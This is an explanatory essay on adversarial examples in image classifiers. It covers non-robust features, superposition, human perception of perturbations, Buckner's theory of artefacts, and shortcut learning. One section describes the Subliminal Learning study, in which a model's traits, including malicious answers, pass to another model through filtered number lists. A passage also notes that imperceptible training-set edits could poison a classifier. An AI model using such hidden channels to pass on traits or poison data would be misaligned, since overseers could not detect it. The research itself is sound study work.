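Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, whether or not the feature is robust. Adversarial training replaces each training picture with the allowed version that most increases the network's error, so the network gains nothing from features that an attacker can reverse.

Robustness in this sense depends on which changes are allowed, and people choose those to match what they overlook. The definition also covers different kinds of features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives two constructions, one of which mixes a robust feature with a useless fragile one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition empty, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For example, a feature could match the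 outline of the animal but take the opposite value on any picture that nature would never produce. Goodman's "grue" is constructed in the same way. The definition alone therefore cannot show that photographs contain anything surprising, which is why the experiments are needed.

### Cats labelled "deer"

The better-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training.

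1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs with their correct labels. It gets 95.3% of the test photographs right.
2. Give every training photograph the label of the next class in the list, so that cats become "deer" and dogs become "frog".
3. Alter each photograph very slightly, until the network gives it the new label. To a person it still looks like a cat.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and the new labels.
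5. Test the new network on the original test photographs, with correct labels.

A person who learned from this set would call every cat a deer. The new network got 43.7% of the unaltered photographs right, where guessing would give 10%. When each photograph instead got a random new label, the score was 63.3%. On nine groups of ImageNet categories, the network scored 64.4% in the first version and 87.9% with random labels, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

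With the cyclic labels, visible and invisible features predict different labels for an unaltered image. In the training set, a cat's shape and the faint alteration both predicted "deer". In an unaltered cat, the shape still predicts "deer", but any faint cat features predict "cat". The new network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the label that the shape predicted 16.2% of the time. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the new network gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shape's label 65.5% of the time. An adversarially trained network does not use most fragile features, so its alterations contained few of them.

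The random labels are a weaker test because the visible features still carry some information about them, a point on which Engstrom and colleagues agree with a critic. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is 0, but pushing every picture towards its new label raises that to 0.1, and a network could learn from the difference. This cannot explain the result with cyclic labels, because there the visible features are strongly associated with the wrong labels.

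The features also worked on a second set of test photographs, which other researchers had collected later to check for overfitting to the first set. The new networks got 44% of these photographs right after training with cyclic labels and 55% after training with random labels.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools separately trained networks. This would be expected if networks learn the same fragile features from the same kind of photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

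### A training set without the fragile features

The other experiment removed the fragile features instead of isolating them. For each training photograph, the researchers chose a different photograph at random and altered it in 1,000 small steps until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training photograph. They then gave the altered picture the training photograph's label. Because the starting photograph was chosen at random, whatever remained of it had no connection with the label. They trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another set by the same method, using an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

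| Training | Unaltered photographs | Attack with limit 0.25 | Attack with limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

(The limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so a limit of 0.5 lets each change by about 0.009 if the attacker spreads the change evenly.)

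Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network on one set and a completely fragile one on the other, so robustness must depend partly on the data. Most of the fall in accuracy from 95.25% to 85.40% probably comes from rebuilding the pictures, because the control set lost almost as much. The first two rows give a better estimate of how much the fragile features add to accuracy than this fall does. They differ by about 4 percentage points, although adversarial training also makes learning harder in other ways.

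Later tests were less favourable to the robust set. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built similar sets and used a stronger attack that limits the change to each pixel. In one case, a network with ordinary training classified 14.35% of the pictures correctly under the older type of attack and 12.37% under the stronger one. They concluded that choosing the right data is not enough to make a network robust.

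### Did the first network leak what it knew?

Critics could accept the 43.7% score and still doubt that the features were in the photographs. The first network chose the alterations, so they might carry information about that network. The online journal *Distill* published this objection and several others in August 2019.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations were unnecessary. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test photographs. He used it to relabel the 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test photographs.

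In a further experiment, Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". He trained a new network on the clothes with these labels, and it classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. When he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothes to match the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5%. Wallace calls this distillation, the usual term for training one network to imitate another. He interprets the labels as leaking what the first network learned, and the experiment with the mislabelled cats as a special case of distillation.

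Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can have a different design from the old one, so it cannot be copying the old one's internal settings. It must be learning features from the old network, and it does well on real photographs only if those features are useful there. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse on a green background as a frog. A new network that learns to connect green backgrounds with "frog" will often be right, because many frog pictures have green backgrounds.

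This reply seems right that the features are useful, but not that they are in the pictures of clothes. A picture of a dress does not contain the features of an 8 in the way that a picture of a cow contains horns. The first network learned its responses to curves and strokes from real digits with correct labels, and the new network learned those responses from the first network's outputs on many pictures of clothes. Wallace's experiments therefore do not refute the claim that CIFAR-10 contains faint predictive features, but they show that a network can learn such features from pictures that are not their source.

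### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran asked whether one can fool a network without changing any useful feature. A standard attack repeatedly nudges a picture in whatever direction most increases the network's confidence in the wrong label. If the wrong label is "plane", this may turn a picture of a dog slightly blue, because planes usually appear against the sky. To exclude such hints, he trained ten more networks for the same task and required the attack, at each step, to make the target network label the picture "plane" while the ten others, on average, still labeled it "dog".

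His attack fooled the target network about 99% of the time. He then repeated the experiment with cyclic labels, using both attacks.

| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | New network gives the true label | New network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on the total | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
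| Nakkiran's, limit on the total | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new networks learned nothing useful from his alterations and called cats deer, as a person would. So World 1 exists as well, and the same network has faults of both kinds. The results with the standard attack also qualify the original finding. When the change to each pixel was limited, the new network followed the visible features more often than the invisible ones, so networks do not always prefer invisible features when the two conflict.

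An artificial task shows that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile feature. Nakkiran made pictures that were all black or all white, apart from slight random noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A person could sort them by average brightness, and only a huge change to the pixels would defeat that rule. He trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly every label, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by about a hundredth of its normal value then flipped the network's answer for almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

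Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, not that all do, so removing faults from networks will not solve the problem. They also use Nakkiran's result to argue against Wallace. The first network assigns Nakkiran's altered pictures the same labels they carry, yet a new network trained on these pictures does not learn what the first one had learned. Matching the first network's labels is therefore not enough to pass on its useful features.

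Nakkiran also warned, based on the original experiment, that someone who can change every training picture imperceptibly, while leaving the labels correct, should be able to make a network call cats "birds" and dogs "deer". A person who checked the training set would find nothing wrong with it. Going by that experiment's figures, the network would give such shifted answers about 43.7% of the time.

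### Other ways of training

The networks described so far all learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues reasoned that a feature that captures something important about a photograph should also help networks that learn in other ways, so they tried three methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove added noise.

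The researchers built one version of CIFAR-10 from robust features and another from non-robust features, using the same procedure as Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network on each version with each of the four methods, then added a simple classifier to measure how well the network's internal features could sort the original test pictures. They divided each score by the same method's score with normal photographs. The worst result across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues' scores from training with labels were nearly equal, at 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones.

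Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between three network designs trained on labels but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, not "real" features.

This conclusion depends heavily on what "real" means. Training a network to fill in missing patches doesn't reward it for keeping a faint pattern that mainly helps separate cats from deer, so its failure to learn the pattern doesn't show that the pattern fails to predict. The retinal signal that reveals a patient's sex might do badly on this test too. But the result is evidence against treating these features as marks of natural kinds. Members of a natural kind share many properties, so a feature that tracks one should help with many tasks. The non-robust features that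 Li and colleagues tested helped with little besides predicting the labels.

### More features than room

Researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, and researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space those numbers describe. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need many more features. It can fit them in if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm in ordinary pictures because only a few features are active at once.

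An attacker can exploit the overlap. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 unrelated features each overlap a little with "hump", so that raising any of them by 1 raises the hump score by 0.05. Raising all of them by 0.2 adds $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 1$ to the hump score, which might be as much as a real hump adds. A person looking for the hump would find only small, unrelated changes.

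Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. The more features a network packed into those numbers (superposition), the easier it generally was to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and networks trained without it had about twice as much overlap between features. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could only estimate superposition indirectly, and their estimate was lower for robust versions. In the last stage of the ordinary network, a strong attack activated about 351 of the features they had identified, compared with 126 for clean pictures.

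Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which each class has its own inputs and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. Nobody therefore has to judge whether an attack changed the correct class. In 1,000 attempts, they found no adversarial example for a network with as many internal numbers as classes. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer, and they closely followed the direction the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between the network's features.

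They also found a new explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, different networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for neighbouring classes tended to be active together, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Two networks can therefore share a weakness because similar data led them to pack their features similarly, even if the data contains no fragile pattern for both to learn.

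The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had only two numbers for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted the attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but the network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. The researchers also found strong correlations without a narrow layer when they used a setting that pushes a network towards simpler internal representations. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

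The result with the cats labelled "deer" is also hard to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, so a new network can still learn something from them. But a new network starts from random settings and has no overlaps to exploit until it has learned some features. It has to learn from the pictures that a faint pattern goes with the label "deer", and the same pattern then has to help it recognise real deer. Nobody has yet shown in detail how superposition would produce this result without some predictive pattern in the photographs.

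### People are not completely blind to these patterns

Psychological experiments suggest that people can be influenced by some of the features that fool networks. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool several networks at once. They flashed each photograph for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes when the photographs were altered, but the same alterations had less effect when turned upside down. When a picture belonged to neither class, the alteration tended to push people towards the class that the attacker intended. However, each pixel could change by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which is visible on a careful look, and people with more time classed the pictures correctly.

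Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, used pictures that look like abstract patterns but that networks confidently label as ordinary objects. They showed people two labels for each picture, the machine's label and one from another picture, and asked them to guess which the machine had given. People were right 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was above chance for 98% of participants and 94% of the pictures. Buckner notes that people agreed with the machine well above chance for such images made in two different ways.

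People can agree with a network's label for a picture without using the same features as the network. For example, a person can see that a pattern of black and yellow stripes looks more like a school bus than a flute. In 2020 Marin Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five more experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker than originally reported and depended on which pictures and wrong answers the experimenters chose. For some well-known ways of making the pictures, people did not agree with the networks at all.

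In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a photograph, such as one of a vase of flowers. They had altered one version to make neural networks classify it as a cat, and the other to make them classify it as something else. When asked which looked more like a cat, people felt that they were guessing, but they chose the "cat" version reliably more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers think people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities of natural images.

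The effect was small, and it appeared only when the experimenters forced people to choose. The same alterations can make a network confident of the wrong answer. So people and networks differ partly in how strongly these features influence them, since people seem to register some of the patterns with almost no effect on what they see.

### A love of owls hidden in numbers

Language models can also learn from patterns that readers do not find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, and trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

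Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers took a model that gave many malicious answers after training on insecure code. They had it produce numbers and deleted those with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while models trained on numbers from a normal model almost never did.

This looks like Wallace's dresses labelled "8", but Wallace's new networks learned even though they started from fresh random settings. The owl preference mostly failed to pass between models that had started from different base models. The clearest exception was a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably shared a starting point.

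A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the first model's settings differ from the starting point by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on any set of inputs differ from the starting model's outputs by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output changes with each setting. If a copy of the starting model takes a small training step to match the first model's outputs, its settings move in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and $\Delta$ is $\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$, which is never negative. So imitating the first model on any inputs, even lists of numbers, moves the copy towards the first model or leaves the copy unchanged. A model with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the argument does not apply to it.

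Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect and traced it to the few places in the lists where a model that favored another animal would have produced a different number. Most of the effect disappeared when they left these places out of the training. Rewording the requests that produced the lists was also usually enough to suppress it.

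### In the data or in the network?

The owl numbers are a poor candidate for a predictive feature of the world, because they carry information about one model that only a closely related model can use. Nakkiran's alterations are similar, since they exploit one network's faults and are useless to another network trained on the same photographs. But new networks with other designs and starting points learn from the standard alterations to CIFAR-10 and then recognise real cats, which is hard to explain unless real photographs of cats contain something faint that distinguishes them.

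Supporters of the predictive view can therefore say that some features people overlook are in the data, at least for networks trained on labelled pictures. But a successful attack doesn't show that a network has learned something people miss, because the network that sorted black squares from white ones was just as easy to fool. A tester who finds an unfamiliar pattern can start by checking whether unrelated networks can use it on fresh data. However, networks trained on the same collection may all learn its quirks as well as its real regularities. If every cat picture came from one website, for example, they could all learn the same compression trace.

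## The view that some predictive features are artefacts of the learner

A pattern that predicts well may come from the equipment that recorded or processed the data. Buckner thought the debate about adversarial examples had neglected this possibility. Some researchers dismissed the strange features as noise that networks had memorised, while others, persuaded by the experiment with the mislabelled cats, accepted them as signal. Buckner added a third category from signal processing, the *artefact*, a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world.

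A familiar example is lens flare, the bright spots and rings that appear in a photograph when a strong light shines into the lens. Flares give information about the light's position and strength, so they are not noise. But their shape depends on the lens as much as on the light, and a person standing in the scene would not see them. Flares rarely mislead people because people know how they arise.

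### An overshoot that never goes away

Buckner's most exact example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up sine waves, which are easy to calculate with. Suppose the signal is $+1$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi$, then $-1$ until $2\pi$, and so on, so that it jumps by 2 each time. The approximation with $n$ sine waves is

$$S_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \dots + \frac{\sin\,(2n-1)x}{2n-1}\right).$$

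Adding waves brings the sum closer to the signal away from the jumps, but just after an upward jump the sum rises too far before it settles. Its slope is $\frac{2}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\sin 2nx}{\sin x}$, which first falls to zero at $x = \pi/(2n)$, so the sum first peaks there.

| Sine waves | Height of the peak (the signal is 1) | Overshoot as a share of the jump | Position of the peak along the flat stretch |
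|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.273 | 13.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.200 | 10.0% | 25% |
| 5 | 1.182 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 125 | 1.179 | 8.9% | 0.4% |

As $n$ grows, the height of the peak approaches $\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi}\frac{\sin t}{t}\,dt \approx 1.179$. Adding waves makes the overshoot narrower and moves it closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves reduces its height below about 9% of the size of the jump.

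The overshoot is therefore a reliable sign that the signal jumps nearby, but reading the signal's height off the peak gives 1.18 instead of 1. In magnetic resonance scans of the spine, the same effect can look like syringomyelia, a disease in which a fluid-filled cavity forms in the spinal cord.

Buckner uses recordings of a heartbeat to explain why the same artefact can help one person and harm another. A doctor who wants to know the heart's rhythm has to find the sharp changes in voltage within each beat, and the overshoots make these stand out. An engineer who uses the same processed recording to set a pacemaker needs the voltage itself. If the voltage jumped by 1 millivolt, the peak would be about 0.09 millivolts too high, though the error would usually be smaller because the voltage in a real heartbeat changes steeply rather than jumping. Someone who knows what causes the overshoots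 can use them to find the rhythm and correct for them when setting the pacemaker.

Buckner sometimes describes artefacts as any patterns that processing creates, and sometimes as only the unwanted ones. On the second description, the same pattern can be an artefact for one person but not for another. For example, Buckner says that the lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film are not artefacts, because Abrams wanted them there. The first description is more useful for deciding whether to trust a feature, because a pattern's origin doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. By that description, the overshoot in the heartbeat example is an artefact for both the doctor and the engineer, though only the engineer should remove it.

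The first description also has a problem, because read strictly it would make every colour an artefact of the observer's eyes. One way to limit the category is to include only features that change when the instrument changes and the scene stays the same. A different lens moves or removes the flare, but the lamp stays where it was. A blue tit's crown reflects the same ultraviolet light whichever camera records it, so that reflection would not count as an artefact.

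### Three cuts

Buckner sorts features in three steps.

1. Separate the features that predict reliably from those that do not. Testing on held-out data already does this.
2. Divide the predictive features into those that people can make sense of and those that they cannot.
3. Divide the predictive but inscrutable features into artefacts and real patterns that only non-human processing can detect.

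He would treat artefacts with more suspicion until researchers can explain how they arise and reduce their effects. He would not automatically discard them, since a pattern with a known origin can become good evidence. For example, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as the train passes, which could mislead a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same shift in radar echoes to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

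The second distinction equates "scrutable" with "robust", but robustness concerns only whether a feature survives small changes to the input. A signal in the retina that specialists cannot see might survive such changes very well. There is also evidence that fragile features are less separate from familiar ones than the distinction implies. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a classifier for which only non-robust features were useful. It still did much better than chance on test pictures in which only robust features were useful, which suggests that both kinds of feature depend on the same underlying patterns.

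The compression trace in the invented cow photographs is hard to classify at the third cut because it is an artefact of the website's software but not of the network. A claim that a feature is an artefact is therefore incomplete unless it includes which instrument produced the feature. The source also affects the remedy, since redesigning the network would not remove a trace that the website left.

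### Ensembles and containments

For his third distinction, Buckner began with two kinds of non-robust feature borrowed from Goh, who had studied features that are weighted sums of pixel values. Under attack, the usefulness of such a feature falls by an amount that grows with the size of the allowed change and the feature's sensitivity to it. Goh broke down pictures of trucks and frogs into basic patterns and found none that was both useful and fragile. The finest patterns were fragile but also the least useful. He had to combine patterns to get features that were both useful and fragile.

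An *ensemble* combines many features that are nearly useless alone. Suppose there are 100 features, each with a usefulness of 0.08. They are uncorrelated with one another and each has variance 1. Their sum has variance 100, so we divide it by 10 to bring the variance back to 1. The usefulness of the result is $100 \times 0.08 / 10 = 0.8$. Now let an attacker shift each of the 100 features by 0.15. A single feature's usefulness falls to $0.08 - 0.15 = -0.07$, and that of the ensemble falls to $0.8 - 100 \times 0.15/10 = -0.7$. The ensemble is very useful on ordinary pictures and worse than useless under attack. (Buckner describes ensembles as robust, but Goh constructed them as examples of features that are not.)

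A *containment* mixes a good feature with a bad one. Let $r$ be a robust feature, such as the animal's outline, with a usefulness of 0.8 that an attacker can lower by only 0.1. Let $n$ be an irrelevant flicker in the pixels, with a usefulness of 0, which the attacker can shift by 2. The two are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the mixture $f = 0.8r + 0.6n$ also has variance 1. Its usefulness is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. An attacker can lower this by $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 2 = 1.28$, to $-0.64$. The mixture is a useful non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but all its usefulness comes from the outline.

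Buckner would be willing to keep ensembles, which he compares in the preprint to textures that people might name if they could recognise them. He regards containments as unwanted artefacts, because a better feature is always available. In the example, using $r$ alone raises the usefulness from 0.64 to 0.8, and from $-0.64$ to 0.7 under attack. He also finds containments "gerrymandered" in the same way as "grue", which combines a stone's colour with the irrelevant detail of when someone examined it.

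The comparison with grue is only partly right. As with "green" and "grue", neither description is basic, since we can define the outline in terms of the mixture, as $r = (f - 0.6n)/0.8$, just as easily as the reverse. But "green" and "grue" fit all the past evidence equally well, whereas $r$ predicts better than $f$ on the data at hand, so a tester can discover that $f$ is the worse feature without solving Goodman's riddle. It is also unclear why a containment should count as an artefact in the way the lens flare does, because a feature can be a bad mixture whatever process produced it.

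Containments cannot explain how a network learned to recognise cats from pictures of cats labelled "deer". Altering a picture of a cat so that a network calls it a deer would reverse the flicker $n$ but barely change the outline $r$. A new network trained on the altered pictures would learn that a cat's outline means "deer". Since the flicker would not help on real photographs, the network would mislabel real cats, as Engstrom and colleagues point out. But the new networks gave the true label much more often than chance, so the features that Buckner was readiest to call artefacts are not responsible for that result.

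### How to recognise an artefact

Buckner suggests finding out which network designs and settings produce which features. The example he would follow is *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), which examines faint grids that appeared in pictures made by neural networks. Many such networks build a large picture from a small one by deconvolution, in which each point of the small picture paints a square in the large one. If the squares are three pixels wide but two pixels apart, they overlap. Along a row, every second pixel gets two coats and the others get one. The same happens down each column, and the effects multiply, so a pixel can get one, two or four coats.

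The researchers found the grid even in pictures from untrained networks with random settings. The grid disappeared when they replaced deconvolution with simple enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution. This is strong evidence that deconvolution caused the grid, but the case was unusually easy because everyone could see the grid and knew that it did not belong in a picture of a face. When people can't recognise a feature, nobody knows in advance what the clean version should look like.

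If only one network design produces a feature, the design may create the pattern, or it may be the only one able to detect it, as only some eyes can detect ultraviolet. Engstrom and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they say that certain designs may be the only ones able to learn some useful features behind adversarial examples.

Buckner also suggests triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully trustworthy. They ask the same question in several ways, such as by survey and interview, and trust an answer more if it keeps coming up. A machine learning researcher could similarly train many different networks on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one.

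This evidence is stronger when the methods have different faults. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each of five methods has a 10% chance of producing the same false pattern. If the chances are independent, all five will produce it only once in 100,000 cases. If one shared operation causes the pattern, all five will produce it in 10% of cases. Odena and colleagues found checkerboard patterns both in networks that generate pictures and in networks that redraw photographs in the style of a painting. The two kinds of network learn in different ways, but both used deconvolution. Buckner recognises that researchers who don't know which settings cause an artefact don't know which ones to vary.

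The test for interaction fingerprints that Buckner proposed in the preprint is a case of a more general test of whether changing a feature changes anything else. He connects this test with an idea from Plato's *Sophist*, often paraphrased as "to be is to have causal power". He gives the example of cycling through a forest in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him migraine auras, jagged shapes that spread across his vision. He had them nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day. But taking medicine to stop the aura would have changed nothing about the forest.

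This test identifies the aura correctly, but it also rejects some features that are clearly real. Fever is a real sign of infection, yet lowering the fever with a drug does not remove the infection. An animal's outline would also fail, because covering a camel's hump does not turn it into a cow. Buckner himself suspects the test may be too strong, and suggests that some sciences could settle for a pattern that holds across many situations. The published version of his paper does not include the test.

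A more promising experiment is to change the possible causes and see whether the feature changes. Photographing the same cow with different cameras and compression settings would show whether a feature depends on the animal or the equipment. This assumes that researchers can vary the animal and the equipment separately and have thought of the right equipment to vary. They also need access to the things photographed, which someone with only an archive of old photographs lacks.

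### Living with strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, consider what hospitals should do while nobody has a theory of artefacts. They call an error strange if it results from something in the input that people do not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find the mistake absurd. Such errors can occur without anyone causing them on purpose, and researchers have collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that produce them.

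Rathkopf and Heinrichs take an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube. Very occasionally, he looks at a cube and calls it a hippopotamus. Most people would then trust Roger less, even if he made fewer mistakes than anyone else. Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply this to an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a program that is right in 990. The doctor may still be the better one to believe, because the program's ten mistakes may be much worse than the doctor's fifty. For example, if an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a strange one does 10, the program does more harm than the doctor once five of its ten mistakes are strange.

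Humphreys suggested relying only on systems whose answers never fall further than a fixed distance from the truth, with distance based on experts' judgments of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two problems with using this as a rule for hospitals. Testers can only say that they have not yet seen an answer beyond the limit, and the rule might exclude very accurate programs in favour of less accurate ones with more familiar faults. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that people will have to live with strange errors "unless and until" researchers have the theory that Buckner wants. In practice, this means telling patients about the risk and compensating those who are harmed, even when nobody is to blame.

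Their advice would still be sensible if researchers had a theory of artefacts, because such a theory would not prevent every strange error. A network could also make an absurd mistake when something disturbs a real but fragile pattern it relies on.

### Does a theory of artefacts require an answer to Goodman?

*The strangest error*, an unsigned post from HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, argues that the theory of artefacts Buckner wants is impossible. On this argument, such a theory would have to let us predict, without running a system, which artefacts it will pick up. But only the trained system picks up exactly those patterns, and there is no reason to expect another method to predict the same ones, or even similar ones. A theory that could do so would amount to a justified general principle of induction. If Goodman's riddle has no solution, there is no such principle,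 and so there can be no theory of artefacts.

The checkerboards are a good counterexample. Odena and colleagues explained them from the width and spacing of the painted squares, and the grid appeared before the networks had learned anything. Likewise, calculating the 9% overshoot in the Gibbs phenomenon requires no prediction about nature. Working out what a known procedure does to its input is different from predicting what the next emerald will look like. Researchers do rely on induction when they assume that their computers will work tomorrow as they did today, but so does everyone who studies lenses. Photographers have a theory of lens flares even though the riddle is unsolved, so the riddle doesn't rule out a theory of artefacts in networks either.

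Buckner's view also doesn't require predicting artefacts without running the system. Photographers learned about lens flares by taking photographs, and researchers can likewise train a network, study the patterns it uses and then look for their causes.

The objection is stronger against a complete theory that would list every artefact a network could ever acquire. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even spacing often learn to produce similar grids, so the spacing of the squares does not fully determine the checkerboards. The features a network learns also depend on what its data contain. To decide that such a feature is a real pattern, researchers have to predict that it will hold in new cases, and Goodman's riddle applies to that prediction as to any other. A theory of artefacts could therefore explain particular known faults without showing that everything else is real. HLRS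 may be right that another fault can arise once one is removed, but the same is true of cameras, which people still use to collect evidence.

### Do the experiments contain any artefacts?

The adversarial examples from which Nakkiran's new networks learned nothing useful do not reach Buckner's third cut. They fail the first because they do not predict, whereas a lens flare at least carries information about a lamp. The number lists that passed on a preference for owls come closer to being artefacts, because a model left a systematic trace in them, but they contain no information about owls.

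The faint features in the mislabelled cats predict, so they reach the third cut, but triangulation gives conflicting answers about them. Comparing network designs suggests that they are real, because several designs learned them from labelled pictures. They look more like artefacts when ways of training are compared, because Li and colleagues found that they were of little use to networks that learned without labels. Buckner's proposal does not specify how different two methods must be, and the verdict here depends on that.

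Also, some of the apparently alien information may be familiar. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features can leak into the version of the experiment with random labels, where they could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. He found no evidence of this leak in the version with cyclic labels.

The best candidate for an artefact of the learner is interference between features that a network has packed too closely together. In small artificial tasks, researchers have traced attacks to this interference, much as Odena and colleagues traced checkerboard patterns to deconvolution. But nobody has shown that the interference itself helps a network classify new photographs. None of these experiments has isolated a pattern that predicts something about the world, makes no sense to people and has been shown to come from the network's own processing.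 Buckner's third category is coherent and has clear examples in optics and signal processing, but it is still a conjecture that any features of image classifiers belong to it.

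## Which features still work when the setting changes

Researchers find out whether a feature will keep predicting by changing the setting and testing again, because knowing where the feature comes from is not enough to tell. They call a feature a *shortcut* if it predicts the label in the training setting but fails in other settings that matter.

### Colour against shape

Coloured MNIST is a small artificial task that shows how ordinary training leads a model to learn a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

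1. Label the digits 0 to 4 "low" and the digits 5 to 9 "high".
2. Switch the labels of a random quarter of the pictures. A digit's shape now points to its label 75% of the time.
3. Colour each digit red or green, using one colour for "low" and the other for "high". The colour matches the label in 80% of the pictures in one training setting and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test setting.

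Suppose there are 4,000 training pictures, half from each training setting. On average they divide like this:

| | Colour points to the label | Colour points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape points to the label | 2,550 | 450 |
| Shape points away from it | 850 | 150 |

Colour gives the right answer for 3,400 pictures (85%) and shape for 3,000 (75%). They give different answers for 1,300 pictures, and colour is right for about 850 of those. A learner optimised only for accuracy therefore does best by following colour and ignoring shape. In the test setting, this rule is right 10% of the time.

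An ordinary network classified 87.4% of the digit pictures correctly in the training settings but only 17.1% in the test setting, where guessing would give 50%. A network that saw only grey versions of the pictures scored 73.5% in the training settings and 73.0% in the test setting.

### The same relation in every setting

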